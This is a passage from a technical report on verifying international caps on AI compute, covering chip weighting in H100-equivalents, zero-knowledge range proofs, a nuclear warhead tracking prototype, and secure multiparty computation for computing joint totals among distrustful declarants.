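An agreement might limit the size of each site as well as the total, because a big training run needs many chips working together. The verifier already holds a commitment to each site's weighted figure. If the limit is 60,000 H100-equivalents per site, or 120 in the example's units, the verifier divides 4^120 by the northern site's commitment, 1437. The result, 1228, is a commitment to the site's headroom, the 8 units left below the limit. The country proves that this committed number is between 0 and 127, then does the same for the southern site's headroom of 50.

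Because both limits use the same four commitments, the country can't use one set of figures for the site limit and a different set for the total.

The extra checks take little data and computing time. For a country with 100 sites and ten chip types, the proof would cover 1,000 counts, 100 site headrooms and one total headroom, rounded up to 2,048 entries. Based on the size formula and timings for Bulletproofs given earlier, it would be 1,312 bytes long and take about 13 seconds to make and 3 to check. The 1,000 commitments would take up another 32 kilobytes.

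Deciding what counts as one site is harder. A country could list one large building as two rows, each under the limit. To cover this case, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a location, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between their machines, or if they are networked to run jobs together. When the links between buildings are public, the verifier can multiply the commitments of linked buildings and apply the limit to the result. A country that wants to keep its network secret needs a more general kind of proof.

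### Hiding the number of sites and the types of chip

The number of rows in a declaration would normally reveal the number of sites. To hide it, an agreement can fix a table of, say, 64 rows for sites and ten columns for chip types, which every declarant fills in completely in every round. Commitments to zero fill the empty rows, as they filled the spare entries in the range proof. Rivals learn only that the country has at most 64 sites. The table should have plenty of rows from the start, because a request for more would reveal that the country was expanding.

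The same table hides which chips each site has, because every site has an entry for every chip type and most entries may be zero.

If rows are anonymous, a country could use the same row to pass inspections at two sites. Suppose an inspector counts 20,000 H100s at one site, and the country opens a row that lists 20,000. A month later, another inspector counts 20,000 at a second site. The country could open the same row again, having declared only 20,000 of the 40,000 chips. Each row therefore needs a further commitment to the site's identity, which the country opens together with the counts.

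A column for every chip type becomes clumsy when the list of types is very long. A row can instead hide the type too. The country then commits to the count n, the weight w and their product, and gives two further proofs.

**Membership.** The country has to show that w is on the agreed list. The verifier divides the commitment to w by g raised to each listed weight in turn. If w is on the list, one of the results is a commitment to zero, which is a power of h alone. The country proves that one of the results has this form without revealing which. The proof extends the method used to show that a digit is 0 or 1, with one exchange for each listed weight.

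Let N, W and P be the commitments to the count, the weight w and their product. If the country is honest, P equals N^w times some power of h that the country can calculate. To prove that the product is correct, it therefore only has to show that the w hidden in W is also the exponent on N in this equation. It picks random numbers a, b and c, and sends g^a × h^b and N^a × h^c. The verifier replies with a challenge e. The country answers with a + e × w and two similar numbers for the blinding values. The verifier uses a + e × w in both checks, so the weight has to be the same in both.

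In this version, two chips with the same weight become indistinguishable. This doesn't affect the total, but it makes it harder for an inspector to compare a row with the model in the rack. The country also has to make new commitments whenever a weight changes. For a list of ten or even a hundred chip types, the fixed table looks simpler, since 64 rows and 100 columns take up only about 205 kilobytes.

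### The weights decide the result

The proof shows that a weighted sum is under the cap. Negotiators have to decide whether the weights measure anything useful, and their choice of weights can determine whether the sum stays under the cap or exceeds it.

The H20 has far less processing performance than the H100. Tom's Hardware puts it at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower in AI work. The larger figure matches the weight of 0.15 and is also consistent with two other sources. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the newer H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the US think tank IFP, states that the H100 and H200 have the same processing performance.

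Memory gives a very different picture. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of it, compared with the H100's 80. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor, is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. The usual figure for the H20 is 4, which would give it a weight of about 1.19. The country in the example, with 70,000 H100s and 140,000 H20s, then gets these totals:

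| What the weight measures | Weight of one H20 | Total in H100-equivalents | Within the cap of 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 0.015 to 0.03 | 72,000 to 74,000 | Yes |
| Processing performance | 0.15 | 91,000 | Yes |
| Speed in AI work, most favourable estimate | 0.30 | 112,000 | No |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 237,000 | No |
| Memory size | 1.20 | 238,000 | No |

The country complies only if an H20 counts for less than about 0.21 of an H100, so the exact bandwidth figure does not change the verdict.

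Training large models depends heavily on operations per second, while running a finished model, called inference, often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20 beats the H100 on some inference work, with 20 per cent more tokens per second at its peak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, likewise calls computational operations "only half the story" in *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, compares hardware for running models using memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

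The same difficulty arises with chips that aren't export versions. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* compares Nvidia's H100 with AMD's MI300X, which is 1.32 times the H100 by 8-bit operations, 1.58 times by memory bandwidth and 2.4 times by memory size. A data centre with 10,000 MI300Xs could therefore count as 13,200, 15,800 or 24,000 H100s.

Negotiators can cap more than one measure. Because the sealed numbers are chip counts, the verifier can raise the same commitments to a second set of weights to get a second total. The country compares this total with a second cap by adding one entry to the range proof. Scher and colleagues do something similar without cryptography, adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes (the memory of 16 H100s) to their limit of 16 H100-equivalents on a cluster's processing power. Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit, but exceeding the processing limit would take more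 than a hundred.

A second measure also makes it harder to design chips around the rules, as Nvidia has done before. US controls in October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for processing power and for the speed of connections between chips, but set no threshold for memory bandwidth. Allen, in written testimony to the US House science committee, describes the H800 as a degraded H100 that Nvidia developed specifically to comply with these controls. A cap that measured only processing performance would similarly encourage countries to build chips with modest processors and a lot of fast memory.

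### New chips and shorter numbers

A chip that isn't on the list has no weight, so the country can't enter it in the table. Adding a chip to the list could take a long time. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to definitions, but the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, the body's head can immediately change some limits for thirty days, but not the definition of an H100-equivalent. If a new chip counted for nothing until then, a country about to install it would gain from a long argument over its weight. An agreement could prevent this by giving every unlisted chip the highest weight on the list until the parties agree on a weight for it.

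Once they agree, the cryptography is easy to update. For a new chip, the country adds a column. If an existing chip's weight changes, the old commitments remain valid because they contain chip counts. The verifier raises each one to the power of the new weight, and the country provides a new proof for the resulting headroom.

Changes in number formats are harder to handle, because they alter what existing chips can do. AI developers have been moving to shorter numbers, which take less time to multiply. The H100's shortest format is 8 bits, in which it performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the newer B200 at 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. By total processing performance, a B200 counts as 9,000 × 4 / 15,824, or about 2.3 H100s. If the rule counted raw operations in each chip's shortest format, a B200 would count as about 4.5 H100s.

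The draft by Scher and colleagues uses both approaches. It measures capacity by processing performance, but for training runs it counts the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. A B200 working on 4-bit numbers would therefore count as 2.3 H100s towards a capacity cap, while each operation it performed would count in full towards a limit on operations. A country could then reach one of the two caps described at the beginning of this report long before the other.

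Published totals also depend on the measure used to compare chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents based on peak speed on 8-bit numbers. This measure differs from processing performance and gives less weight to chips that lack fast 8-bit arithmetic. IFP estimates that unrestricted exports of H200s would shrink the US lead over China in compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers.

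The ageing of the H100 matters less, because the H100 as a unit of compute is a fixed number and would still work if no H100s remained in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the chip had fallen below ten per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue.

### When the rules outgrow sums

A treaty on chips would contain rules that aren't sums. Several in the draft by Scher and colleagues depend on conditions or on earlier declarations:

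- A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
- A country must announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead, so a fall in one site's count should match an earlier notice.
- A country shouldn't be able to enter one serial number twice in its register or swap one chip for another.

For rules like these, the country can use a SNARK, the general kind of proof mentioned earlier. Someone first has to translate the rules into a circuit, which is a long list of small equations called constraints. In the common format, each constraint requires one hidden quantity times another to equal a third. For example, one constraint can require that weight times count equals contribution, and another can require that a digit b is 0 or 1, written as b × (b − 1) = 0. An "if" becomes multiplication by a hidden digit. For a link between two sites, the digit is 1 if the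 link exists and 0 if it doesn't. The second site's figure is multiplied by this digit before being added to the first site's, so it counts only if the link exists. To show that no serial number appears twice, the country can sort the numbers and prove that each is larger than the one before.

A range proof for a 32-bit number takes about 33 constraints, so a thousand sites and their total need roughly 33,000. The circuit gets much larger if it reads its data from sealed declarations, because it must then repeat the sealing calculation. If the seal is a standard hash function, repeating it can take far more constraints than checking the rules.

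The country proves the whole list at once. Both Bulletproofs and Groth16 allow this, but the time to check a Bulletproof grows with the size of the circuit, while a Groth16 proof takes milliseconds to check however long the list is. Groth16 needs a new trusted setup for every new circuit, so if the chip weights were built into the circuit, the parties would have to repeat the setup each time a weight changed. The weights should instead be public inputs, which both sides supply when they make or check a proof.

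### A tracking system for nuclear warheads

The most developed example of treaty rules in a circuit comes from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a prototype that tracks individual warheads through their working lives while keeping the records sealed. The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and bombers and attributed a number of warheads to each, but didn't track the warheads themselves. This left out smaller, shorter-range weapons, of which the US government thinks Russia has 1,000 to 2,000.

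Each warhead has a "passport", a table that gains a row whenever something happens to it, such as a move, a repair or a change of status. A row has eleven fields, including the time, the place, the operation, the people responsible and the identity of certain parts. When an event occurs, the owner goes through the following steps:

1. It hashes each field together with its own random-looking value, which does the job of a blinding value.
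2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is the commitment to the row.
3. The row's own fields include the commitment to the warhead's previous row. Altering an old row would change its commitment and break every later link in the chain.
4. It makes a SNARK proof that the step from the previous row to the new one follows the treaty's rules.
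5. It sends the commitment and the proof to the other side, which checks the proof and stores the commitment.

Perry and Zhukov drew up the rules with retired staff of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency who had worked with both countries' inventory systems. Places, statuses and operations must come from agreed lists, which is checked with the same membership test used for a hidden chip type, and time must move forward. In the American rules, a handover needs two different people, and a trip from the base to a missile silo at Minot or Malmstrom must take between 1 and 360 minutes.

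The prototype hashes everything with both the American SHA-256 and Russia's GOST R 34.11-94 and puts the results side by side, because neither government would want to depend on a hash function that the other had standardised. To swap the contents of a sealed row, a cheater would have to break both functions. But if either function leaked something about its input, the pair would leak it too, so Perry and Zhukov's conclusion that weakness in one function doesn't affect overall security holds for binding but not for hiding.

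At agreed intervals, each side can challenge the other to open chosen fields of a chosen row. The hashes alongside the path through the tree prove that the opened fields belong to the original commitment, and the other fields stay hidden. Even a few fields can reveal a lot. In one of the paper's examples, Russia asks about a single row and learns that it records maintenance in Texas. Russia can also work out the previous row's location and status from the link between the two rows and the rules about which events may follow others.

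A rule can be broken without anyone cheating. In another example, a Russian train is due to take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays it by 24 hours. Russia can't prove compliance, so it marks the row as an exception, reveals the explanation and proves only that it has done so. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission. A valid proof therefore means either that the rules were followed or that the owner declared an exception, which people still have to judge.

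The circuit has 23,254,511 constraints for the Russian rules and 23,266,813 for the American ones. On a rented server with 64 gigabytes of memory, preparing the data took about four and a half minutes and making the proof about 33 minutes, averaged over 92 Russian and 59 American test cases. Each proof was 384 bytes long and took about 23 milliseconds to check. For a treaty with 10,000 updates a day, Perry and Zhukov estimate that 30 years of records would take up 22.3 gigabytes. At the measured speed, that many updates would require about 260 such servers running continuously, a small expense for a nuclear power.

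Most of the circuit's size comes from using SHA-256 out of political caution. Checking one entry in a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits. Switching to Poseidon would greatly reduce the proving time, but both governments would have to trust a newer function that neither has standardised.

The prototype has never handled a real warhead's records. Its passports and rules are invented, though the team tried to make them realistic using unclassified sources. Brown (2023), in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, describes an early version with 50 passports and several dozen rules, which the team showed to 25 officials and experts in December 2022. Asked about attempts to break the system, the team's leader, William Moon, said these would probably begin after the proof of concept. The team's only contact with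 Russia at the time was through the Russian Academy of Sciences, and they had not discussed cryptography. The political prospects have since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

The prototype does not prove any total. Each proof covers two consecutive rows in one warhead's passport, and the published rules contain no limit on the number of warheads. Moon told the audience in 2022 that the first exchange of data would show how many each side had, since every warhead would have its own sealed record. The later paper presents hiding that number as a feature of the design, because nobody can tell which updates belong to the same warhead. But the two sides still exchange commitments to all initial records during setup, and a rival could count those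 unless the owner added empty ones. Neither version includes a proof that a hidden number of warheads is below a limit.

For a compute cap, the prototype's method could work with the weighted sum. Each site, rather than each chip, would have a passport. When chips arrived or left, the country would add a row and prove that the change matched an announced transfer and obeyed the other rules. The row would also contain the site's Pedersen commitments, and the circuit would check that they hid the same counts as the row. The verifier could then add up the latest commitments from all sites as usual, which takes little computation. At the prototype's speed, a site with weekly deliveries would need about 32 hours of server time a year. Nobody appears to have built such a register for chips.

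## How can several declarants compute a joint total that none of them sees in parts?

A single country can prove its own sum, but one cap may cover several declarants that distrust one another, such as three firms sharing a national allowance or a group of states under a common ceiling. The firms can seal their figures as before. But whoever makes the range proof for the headroom must know the headroom and its blinding value, and each firm knows only its own part of both. If the firms already report to a regulator they trust, the regulator can act as a single declarant and make the proof. Otherwise they need secure multiparty computation (MPC).

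Suppose the three firms hold 40,000, 30,000 and 25,000 H100-equivalents, against a joint cap of 100,000. Secret sharing removes a weakness in the simple protocol from the start of this report, in which each firm adds its figure to a running total and passes it on. In that protocol, a firm's two neighbours can work out its figure by comparing the totals they sent and received.

### Splitting the figures

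Each firm splits its figure into three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the figure. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third to make the sum right. As with the toy commitments, sums wrap around at 1019.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 512 | 300 | 247 | 40 |
| Firm B | 118 | 700 | 231 | 30 |
| Firm C | 905 | 64 | 75 | 25 |
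| Column total | 516 | 45 | 553 | 95 |

Each column goes to a different computing party, an organisation that holds shares and runs the calculation. The firms can be the computing parties themselves or appoint outsiders, a choice the next section discusses. Each party adds its column and announces the result. The three results sum to 1114, which wraps around to 95.

Party 1 learns nothing about firm A from the number 512, because it would have been equally likely to receive 512 if firm A had owned no chips. If parties 1 and 2 pool their shares of firm A's figure, they have 512 and 300 but lack the third share, which could be anything, so no amount of computing power would let them work out the figure. All three parties together can recover every firm's figure.

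Addition takes little communication. The firms send out their shares, each party privately adds the shares it receives, and the parties exchange one number each at the end. Multiplying by a public number takes no messages at all, so the parties can apply agreed chip weights to hidden chip counts on their own.

### Surviving an absent party

The additive scheme stops working if one party loses its shares or walks out. Adi Shamir's scheme, from 1979, hides the figure in a curve instead. Firm A picks a random slope, say 333, and draws the line 40 + 333z. It gives each party the height of the line at that party's own number:

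- Party 1 gets 373.
- Party 2 gets 706.
- Party 3 gets 1039, which wraps to 20.

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can compute its height at zero, which is the firm's figure. Parties 1 and 2, for example, compute 2 × 373 − 706 = 40. One point alone is consistent with every possible figure. Adding two lines gives another line whose height at zero is the sum of theirs, so the parties can total the firms' figures as before. With more parties, the firm can use a curve of higher degree, which takes more points to determine.

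However, two colluding parties can now read the figures, whereas the additive scheme would have needed all three. *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes another variant with a similar trade-off, replicated sharing, in which the firm splits its figure into three additive pieces and gives each party two of them.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

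The parties have to start communicating when they multiply two shared values. If x and y are both split into shares, the product xy contains cross terms, such as party 1's share of x times party 2's share of y, that neither party can compute alone.

The standard remedy, due to Donald Beaver, uses a triple of random numbers a, b and c, with c = a × b, which somebody prepares in advance and splits among the parties. Nobody knows the three numbers. Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026), in *CryptDough*, a system for analysing data under MPC, print the procedure as a few lines of code. With x = 5, y = 8 and a triple of 300, 20 and 905 (300 × 20 after wrapping), it goes as follows:

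1. The parties add their shares of x and a, and of y and b, and reveal both results, 305 and 28. The random numbers mask x and y.
2. Each party takes its own shares of y, a and c and computes 305 × y − 28 × a + c. This takes no messages, because 305 and 28 are now public.
3. The results are shares of the product. In total they come to 2440 − 8400 + 905 = −5055, which wraps to 40.

The parties must discard the triple after one use. If they reused it for another x, subtracting one revealed sum from the other would reveal the difference between the two hidden numbers.

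Each multiplication therefore uses one triple and one round of messages. Parties can do many multiplications in the same round if none depends on another's result.

### From a total to a verdict

Once the parties announce the total of 95, any two firms can subtract their combined figures from it and learn the third's. The firms may therefore prefer to publish only whether the total is at or under the cap of 100. To do this, the parties have to compare the cap with a total that they hold in shares.

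The parties first compute shares of the headroom. Party 1 subtracts its column total from 100 and the other two flip the sign of theirs, which gives 603, 974 and 466. These add up to 5 after wrapping at 1019. A small positive headroom lies in the lower half of the range, and a breach lies in the upper half because negative numbers wrap around, so −40 becomes 979. The parties therefore need to learn only which half the headroom is in.

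*Rabbit* (Makri, Rotaru and colleagues, 2021) helped to establish a method that uses a random number r, prepared in advance like a triple. The parties hold shares of r and of each of its binary digits. Suppose r is 700, though none of them knows it.

1. The parties add r to the headroom and reveal the sum, 705. They also add 510, half the circle, and get 1215, which wraps to 196. Neither number says anything about the headroom, because r could be anything.
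2. They ask whether 705 is less than r. It isn't, so the answer is 0.
3. They ask whether 196 is less than r. It is, so the answer is 1.
4. Anyone can see that 196 is less than 510, which gives another 1.
5. They take the first answer, subtract the second and add the third. The result is 0, so the headroom is in the lower half and the firms comply.

With a headroom of −40, the revealed numbers would be 660 and 151, all three answers would be 1, and the result would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, a breach. The rule works by counting how often sums go past the end of the circle. A sum has done so exactly when it is smaller than the number just added, and adding 510 to the headroom goes past the end only if the headroom was in the upper half. The parties can't observe that addition directly, but they can add r and 510 to the headroom in both orders and compare how many times each order goes past the end.

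The answers in steps 2 and 3 stay in shares, because they would reveal something about the headroom to anyone who saw them. Computing them takes the most work. In binary, 705 is 1011000001 and r is 1010111100. The first three digits match and the fourth is 1 in 705 and 0 in r, so 705 is larger. The parties can't see the digits of r, so for every place they have to compute whether all the higher digits match. They do this by multiplying hidden values that are 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ. They multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes four rounds for ten digits.

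Protocols for doing this now need far fewer rounds of communication. A table in *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists a protocol from 2006 with 44 rounds, one from 2007 with 15 and the paper's own with 2. The 2007 protocol, by Nishide and Ohta, takes 279 multiplications per binary digit, plus five, or 8,933 for 32-digit binary numbers, according to *SEPIA* (2009). It compares two hidden numbers using three tests like the one above, as *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) explains. For a cap, two of the three answers are known beforehand, because the cap is public and the total can't reach half the circle if each firm has proved that its entry is small. The remaining test takes 2,977 multiplications.

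### What one comparison costs

*High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (2022) reports a measured speed of 9.7 million multiplications a second for three parties on MP-SPDZ, a widely used open-source framework. At that rate, 2,977 multiplications would take about a third of a millisecond. Most of the running time is spent waiting for messages to cross the network.

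Wang and colleagues timed batches of 10,000 comparisons on a simulated long-distance connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds, a capacity of 100 megabits a second and one lost packet in a hundred:

| Length of the numbers | Parties assumed to | Rabbit | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | follow the protocol | 13.3 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| 32 bits | cheat if they can | 27.3 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
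| 64 bits | follow the protocol | 25.7 seconds | 13.1 seconds |
| 64 bits | cheat if they can | 48.8 seconds | 26.2 seconds |

Even the slowest of these takes 5 milliseconds per comparison. A compute cap needs only one comparison per declaration round, or a few if the agreement caps several measures, so the saving from large batches doesn't apply. The time for a single comparison depends on the number of communication rounds. *SIM* (Yu, Lu and colleagues) gives Rabbit's count as two more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of digits. That makes seven rounds for 32 digits, or about 0.7 seconds at 100 milliseconds per round.

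Wang and colleagues ran everything on one machine and don't say how many parties took part, so their timings don't show how long the protocol would take among three to five organisations on different continents. Their protocol also needs a dealer who hands out the random material and colludes with nobody. If the dealer told party 1 that r was 700, party 1 could work out the headroom from the revealed 705.

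De Viti and colleagues ran most of their tests with three parties on a local network, and also ran some protocols with two to eight. Comparisons took longer with each added party, and the time grew faster for some protocols than for others. They recommend using the smallest group that meets the security need, and note that the popular frameworks are mature mainly for two or three parties.

The parties also exchange little data, at least once the random material is in place. Yu and colleagues split a 64-bit number into eight blocks and look up each block in a prepared table. The tables have 3,840 rows in all, whereas a single table for the whole number would have 2^64. By their formula, the parties then exchange 81 bits in three rounds, compared with 570 bits by the formula they quote for SWIFT, an earlier system.

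Parties on a slow connection can also reduce the number of communication rounds by using garbled circuits, a technique from Andrew Yao in which one party encrypts the whole calculation and another evaluates it. This requires sending far more data, since each binary digit became a 128-bit value in the tests by De Viti and colleagues. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) calls secret sharing round-intensive and garbled circuits bandwidth-intensive. Either method would be adequate for one comparison every three months.

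Waiting for people to submit their figures is likely to take longer than computing the total. In *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics*, Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017) draw on their work adding up wage data for Boston employers, where collecting the inputs could take several days and the computing time was negligible by comparison. They chose the simplest protocol that did the job over the most powerful ones, partly because lawyers and executives had to understand it.

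### Parties that pry and parties that cheat

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest computing parties from malicious ones. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may also send wrong numbers. If the true total were 103, a malicious party could subtract 8 from its share, so that the reported total was 95 and the breach was hidden. Nobody would notice, because the altered share would look as random as the original.

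Bestavros and colleagues add two types in between: covert parties, which cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught, and rational ones, which cheat only if they gain by it. They argue that designers should take account of the law and of reputations, since a body that could lose a lawsuit has good reason to behave. That argument is weaker for a compute cap between states. A government could gain a good deal from a false verdict and no court has authority over it, so it is safer to assume that computing parties will cheat if they can.

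The usual defence is to attach a tag to every shared number. The parties hold shares of a secret key that none of them knows, say 77, and for every shared number x they also hold shares of its tag, 77 × x. A party that takes 8 off the total would also have to take 8 × 77 off the tag. It doesn't know the key, so it has to guess, and its chance of guessing right is one in 1,019 here and practically zero with numbers of realistic size. The parties check that the tags match before they reveal the result.

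The parties also have to check the random material, because an incorrect triple produces an incorrect product. De Viti and colleagues describe the standard test, called sacrifice. The parties open some triples picked at random, check that c = a × b in each, discard them and use the rest.

The resources needed for a joint computation depend on how many cheating participants the protocol has to withstand. Faisal and colleagues timed a large calculation that classified 64 chest X-rays with a neural network and matched the results with health records. They ran it on a simulated long-distance network with a 20-millisecond round trip.

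- With semi-honest parties, it took under 5 minutes.
- With malicious parties in the minority, it took 18 minutes.
- With malicious parties in the majority, it took just over an hour.

The hour leaves out preparing the random material, which can be the larger part of the work. In tests reported in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026), two parties protecting themselves against cheating sent about a thousand times more data in preparation than in the calculation. Those tests computed functions such as square roots, so the ratio for a comparison may be different. The parties can prepare weeks ahead, since the material doesn't depend on anyone's figures, and for a single comparison even a thousand times a few kilobytes is only a few megabytes. Wang and colleagues' timings also suggest that protection against cheating roughly doubles the time the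 comparison takes. Neither the preparation nor the extra time is a good reason to settle for the weaker protection.

Most of these protocols simply stop when they detect cheating, so a computing party that expects an unwelcome verdict can block it by deliberately sending a bad number. Some protocols identify at least one cheating party when this happens, which would make the failure a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. De Viti and colleagues point out that a protocol can guarantee that everyone gets the result only if a majority of the parties are honest.

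A security proof also doesn't guarantee that a protocol is secure. Fantastic Four, a four-party protocol published in 2020, was designed to withstand one malicious party. *ORQ* (2025), a paper on a system that used the protocol, reports that other researchers had since found an attack on it. The system's developers learned of the attack while their paper was under review and had to work out how a repaired version of the protocol would change their results.

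### Holding declarants to their commitments

Tags stop the computing parties from changing a number, but a firm can still enter a false one. Firm A could publish a commitment to 40, which inspectors will later test, and give the computing parties shares of 30. The firms therefore have to show that their shares match their commitments, which the arithmetic of Pedersen commitments makes fairly easy.

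Firm A's commitment to 40, with a blinding value of 3, is 778 in the toy group. It splits the blinding value into shares as well, say 100, 400 and 522, which wrap to 3. Then it publishes a commitment to each party's pair of shares:

| | Share of the figure | Share of the blinding value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 512 | 100 | 348 |
| Party 2 | 300 | 400 | 1401 |
| Party 3 | 247 | 522 | 731 |

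Everyone sees the last column and checks that 348 × 1401 × 731 leaves a remainder of 778 when divided by 2039. Each party privately receives its own two shares and checks them against its own commitment. Party 1, for instance, computes 4^512 × 9^100 modulo 2039 and gets 348. If all the checks pass, the shares must add up to the sealed 40.

Anyone can use the same commitments to immediately identify a computing party that lies about a sum. When party 1 announces its column total of 516, it also announces the total of its blinding shares, and the two numbers must match the product of the three commitments it received. If the firms are willing to publish the joint total, they don't need tags, triples or a dealer.

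The total must also match the firms' commitments. Firm B's commitment to 30 with a blinding value of 4 is 1252, and firm C's to 25 with a blinding value of 5 is 465. The product of the three commitments leaves a remainder of 736, as does 4^95 × 9^12. Even a verifier who trusts none of the computing parties can therefore be sure that 95 is the sum of the committed figures.

Each firm still has to give a range proof for its own commitment, because the wraparound cheat would work here too.

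For a secret total, the comparison has to start from the same shares, but commitments and the best comparison protocols often use arithmetic that is hard to combine. Commitments need a large prime group, in which numbers wrap at about 2^256. De Viti and colleagues found that the best comparison protocols often use numbers that wrap at a power of two, such as 2^64, because processors handle those directly. The parties can either run the comparison on the much longer numbers or convert them and prove that the conversion is correct. Either option adds computing time, though probably seconds rather than hours for one comparison.

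### Encrypting the figures instead

Threshold homomorphic encryption replaces the shares of each figure with shares of a key. Three key-holders each pick a secret number and together publish K, which is g raised to the sum of the three. A firm with figure x picks a random r and posts two values on a public board:

A = g^r and B = g^x × K^r

Multiplying all the firms' A values together and all their B values together gives an encryption of the joint total. Each key-holder raises the combined A to its own secret number. Dividing the combined B by the product of the three results leaves g^95, and a short search finds the 95. The key-holders can decrypt a single firm's entry only if they all agree to do so. With Shamir's scheme, the key can be split so that any two of the three key-holders can decrypt.

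Firms have less to do here than with secret sharing, because each posts one public message and doesn't need a private channel to each computing party. B also has the form of a Pedersen commitment, with K in place of h, so a firm can attach its range proof directly to the encrypted figure, which ensures input consistency with almost no extra work.

Anyone can copy the encrypted figures from the public board today and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt them. Secret sharing avoids this risk, because a rival with too few shares can never work out a figure. The same key also protects every firm's figure in every round that uses it, so key-holders who collude can decrypt them all.

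Getting a verdict instead of a total is about as hard as before. Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen showed around 2000 how to do general MPC on top of threshold encryption, but the key-holders then have to cooperate in every multiplication. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) makes this kind of work easier to check. It presents a proof that somebody correctly combined encrypted values with private inputs matching earlier commitments, and the proof's size doesn't depend on the number of encrypted values.

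### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation does without computing parties altogether. Each pair of firms agrees in private on a random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose that A and B agree on 350, A and C on 820, and B and C on 77. The firms then publish:

- Firm A: 40 + 350 + 820, which wraps to 191.
- Firm B: 30 − 350 + 77, which wraps to 776.
- Firm C: 25 − 820 − 77, which wraps to 147.

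The three numbers add up to 1114, or 95 after wrapping, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Firm A's figure stays hidden unless B and C pool their masks, but if they cooperate, they could find it anyway by subtracting their own figures from the published total.

This method needs the least computation of the three, but it is the most fragile. If firm C fails to publish, the masks it shared with A and B don't cancel, and the other two numbers are useless. Systems built for thousands of unreliable phones solve this by having each participant give the others shares of its masks. A and B could start again without C, but a group of states would first have to decide how to interpret a missing declaration.

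Masking can only produce a total, so firms that want to publish only whether they are within the limit need one of the other methods. Masking does let the firms hold each other to their commitments. Each pair masks its blinding values in the same way, so the verifier can recover the blinding total of 12 and check 95 against 736. If the check fails, somebody has entered a false number, but the verifier can't tell who. To find out, the verifier would need each pair to publish a commitment to its masks at the start, so that it can test every firm's number separately.

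## Who should run the computation, and how many must be honest?

Every method for computing a joint total fails if too many of the computing parties collude. The threshold depends on whether the colluders only read the data they hold or also lie. Whether real organisations will stay below it depends on who they are and who can pressure them.

### How many cheats a protocol can survive

*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) gives the basic limits when every pair of parties has a private channel and cheats have unlimited computing power. The parties can compute any function privately as long as fewer than half of them pool what they see while still following the protocol. If the cheats also lie, they must number fewer than a third of the parties. For some functions, no protocol can do better than these limits.

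The line that hid firm A's figure of 40 shows where the one-third limit comes from. Three parties held its heights, 373, 706 and 20, and any two of them could recover the figure. Suppose party 3 reports a height of 40 instead of 20. Parties 1 and 2 now get a figure of 40, parties 1 and 3 get 30, and parties 2 and 3 get 0. All three figures are plausible, so nobody can tell who lied. A fourth party, with a height of 353, makes it possible to identify the liar, because three of the four points lie on one line and no other line passes through more than two. Tolerating one liar therefore takes four parties, and tolerating two takes seven.

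The computation can tolerate more liars if the parties accept further assumptions. The commitments to shares described earlier would expose party 3, because 40 doesn't match its commitment, but they depend on the discrete logarithm assumption. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* uses cryptography to show that an honest majority is enough. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* reaches the same limit without unproven cryptographic assumptions, but it requires a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone. Governments could approximate one by posting messages on a public website. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) credits Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or with the same result.

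If half or more of the parties may be dishonest, cryptography can still keep the inputs secret and the answer correct, but any single party can stop the computation.

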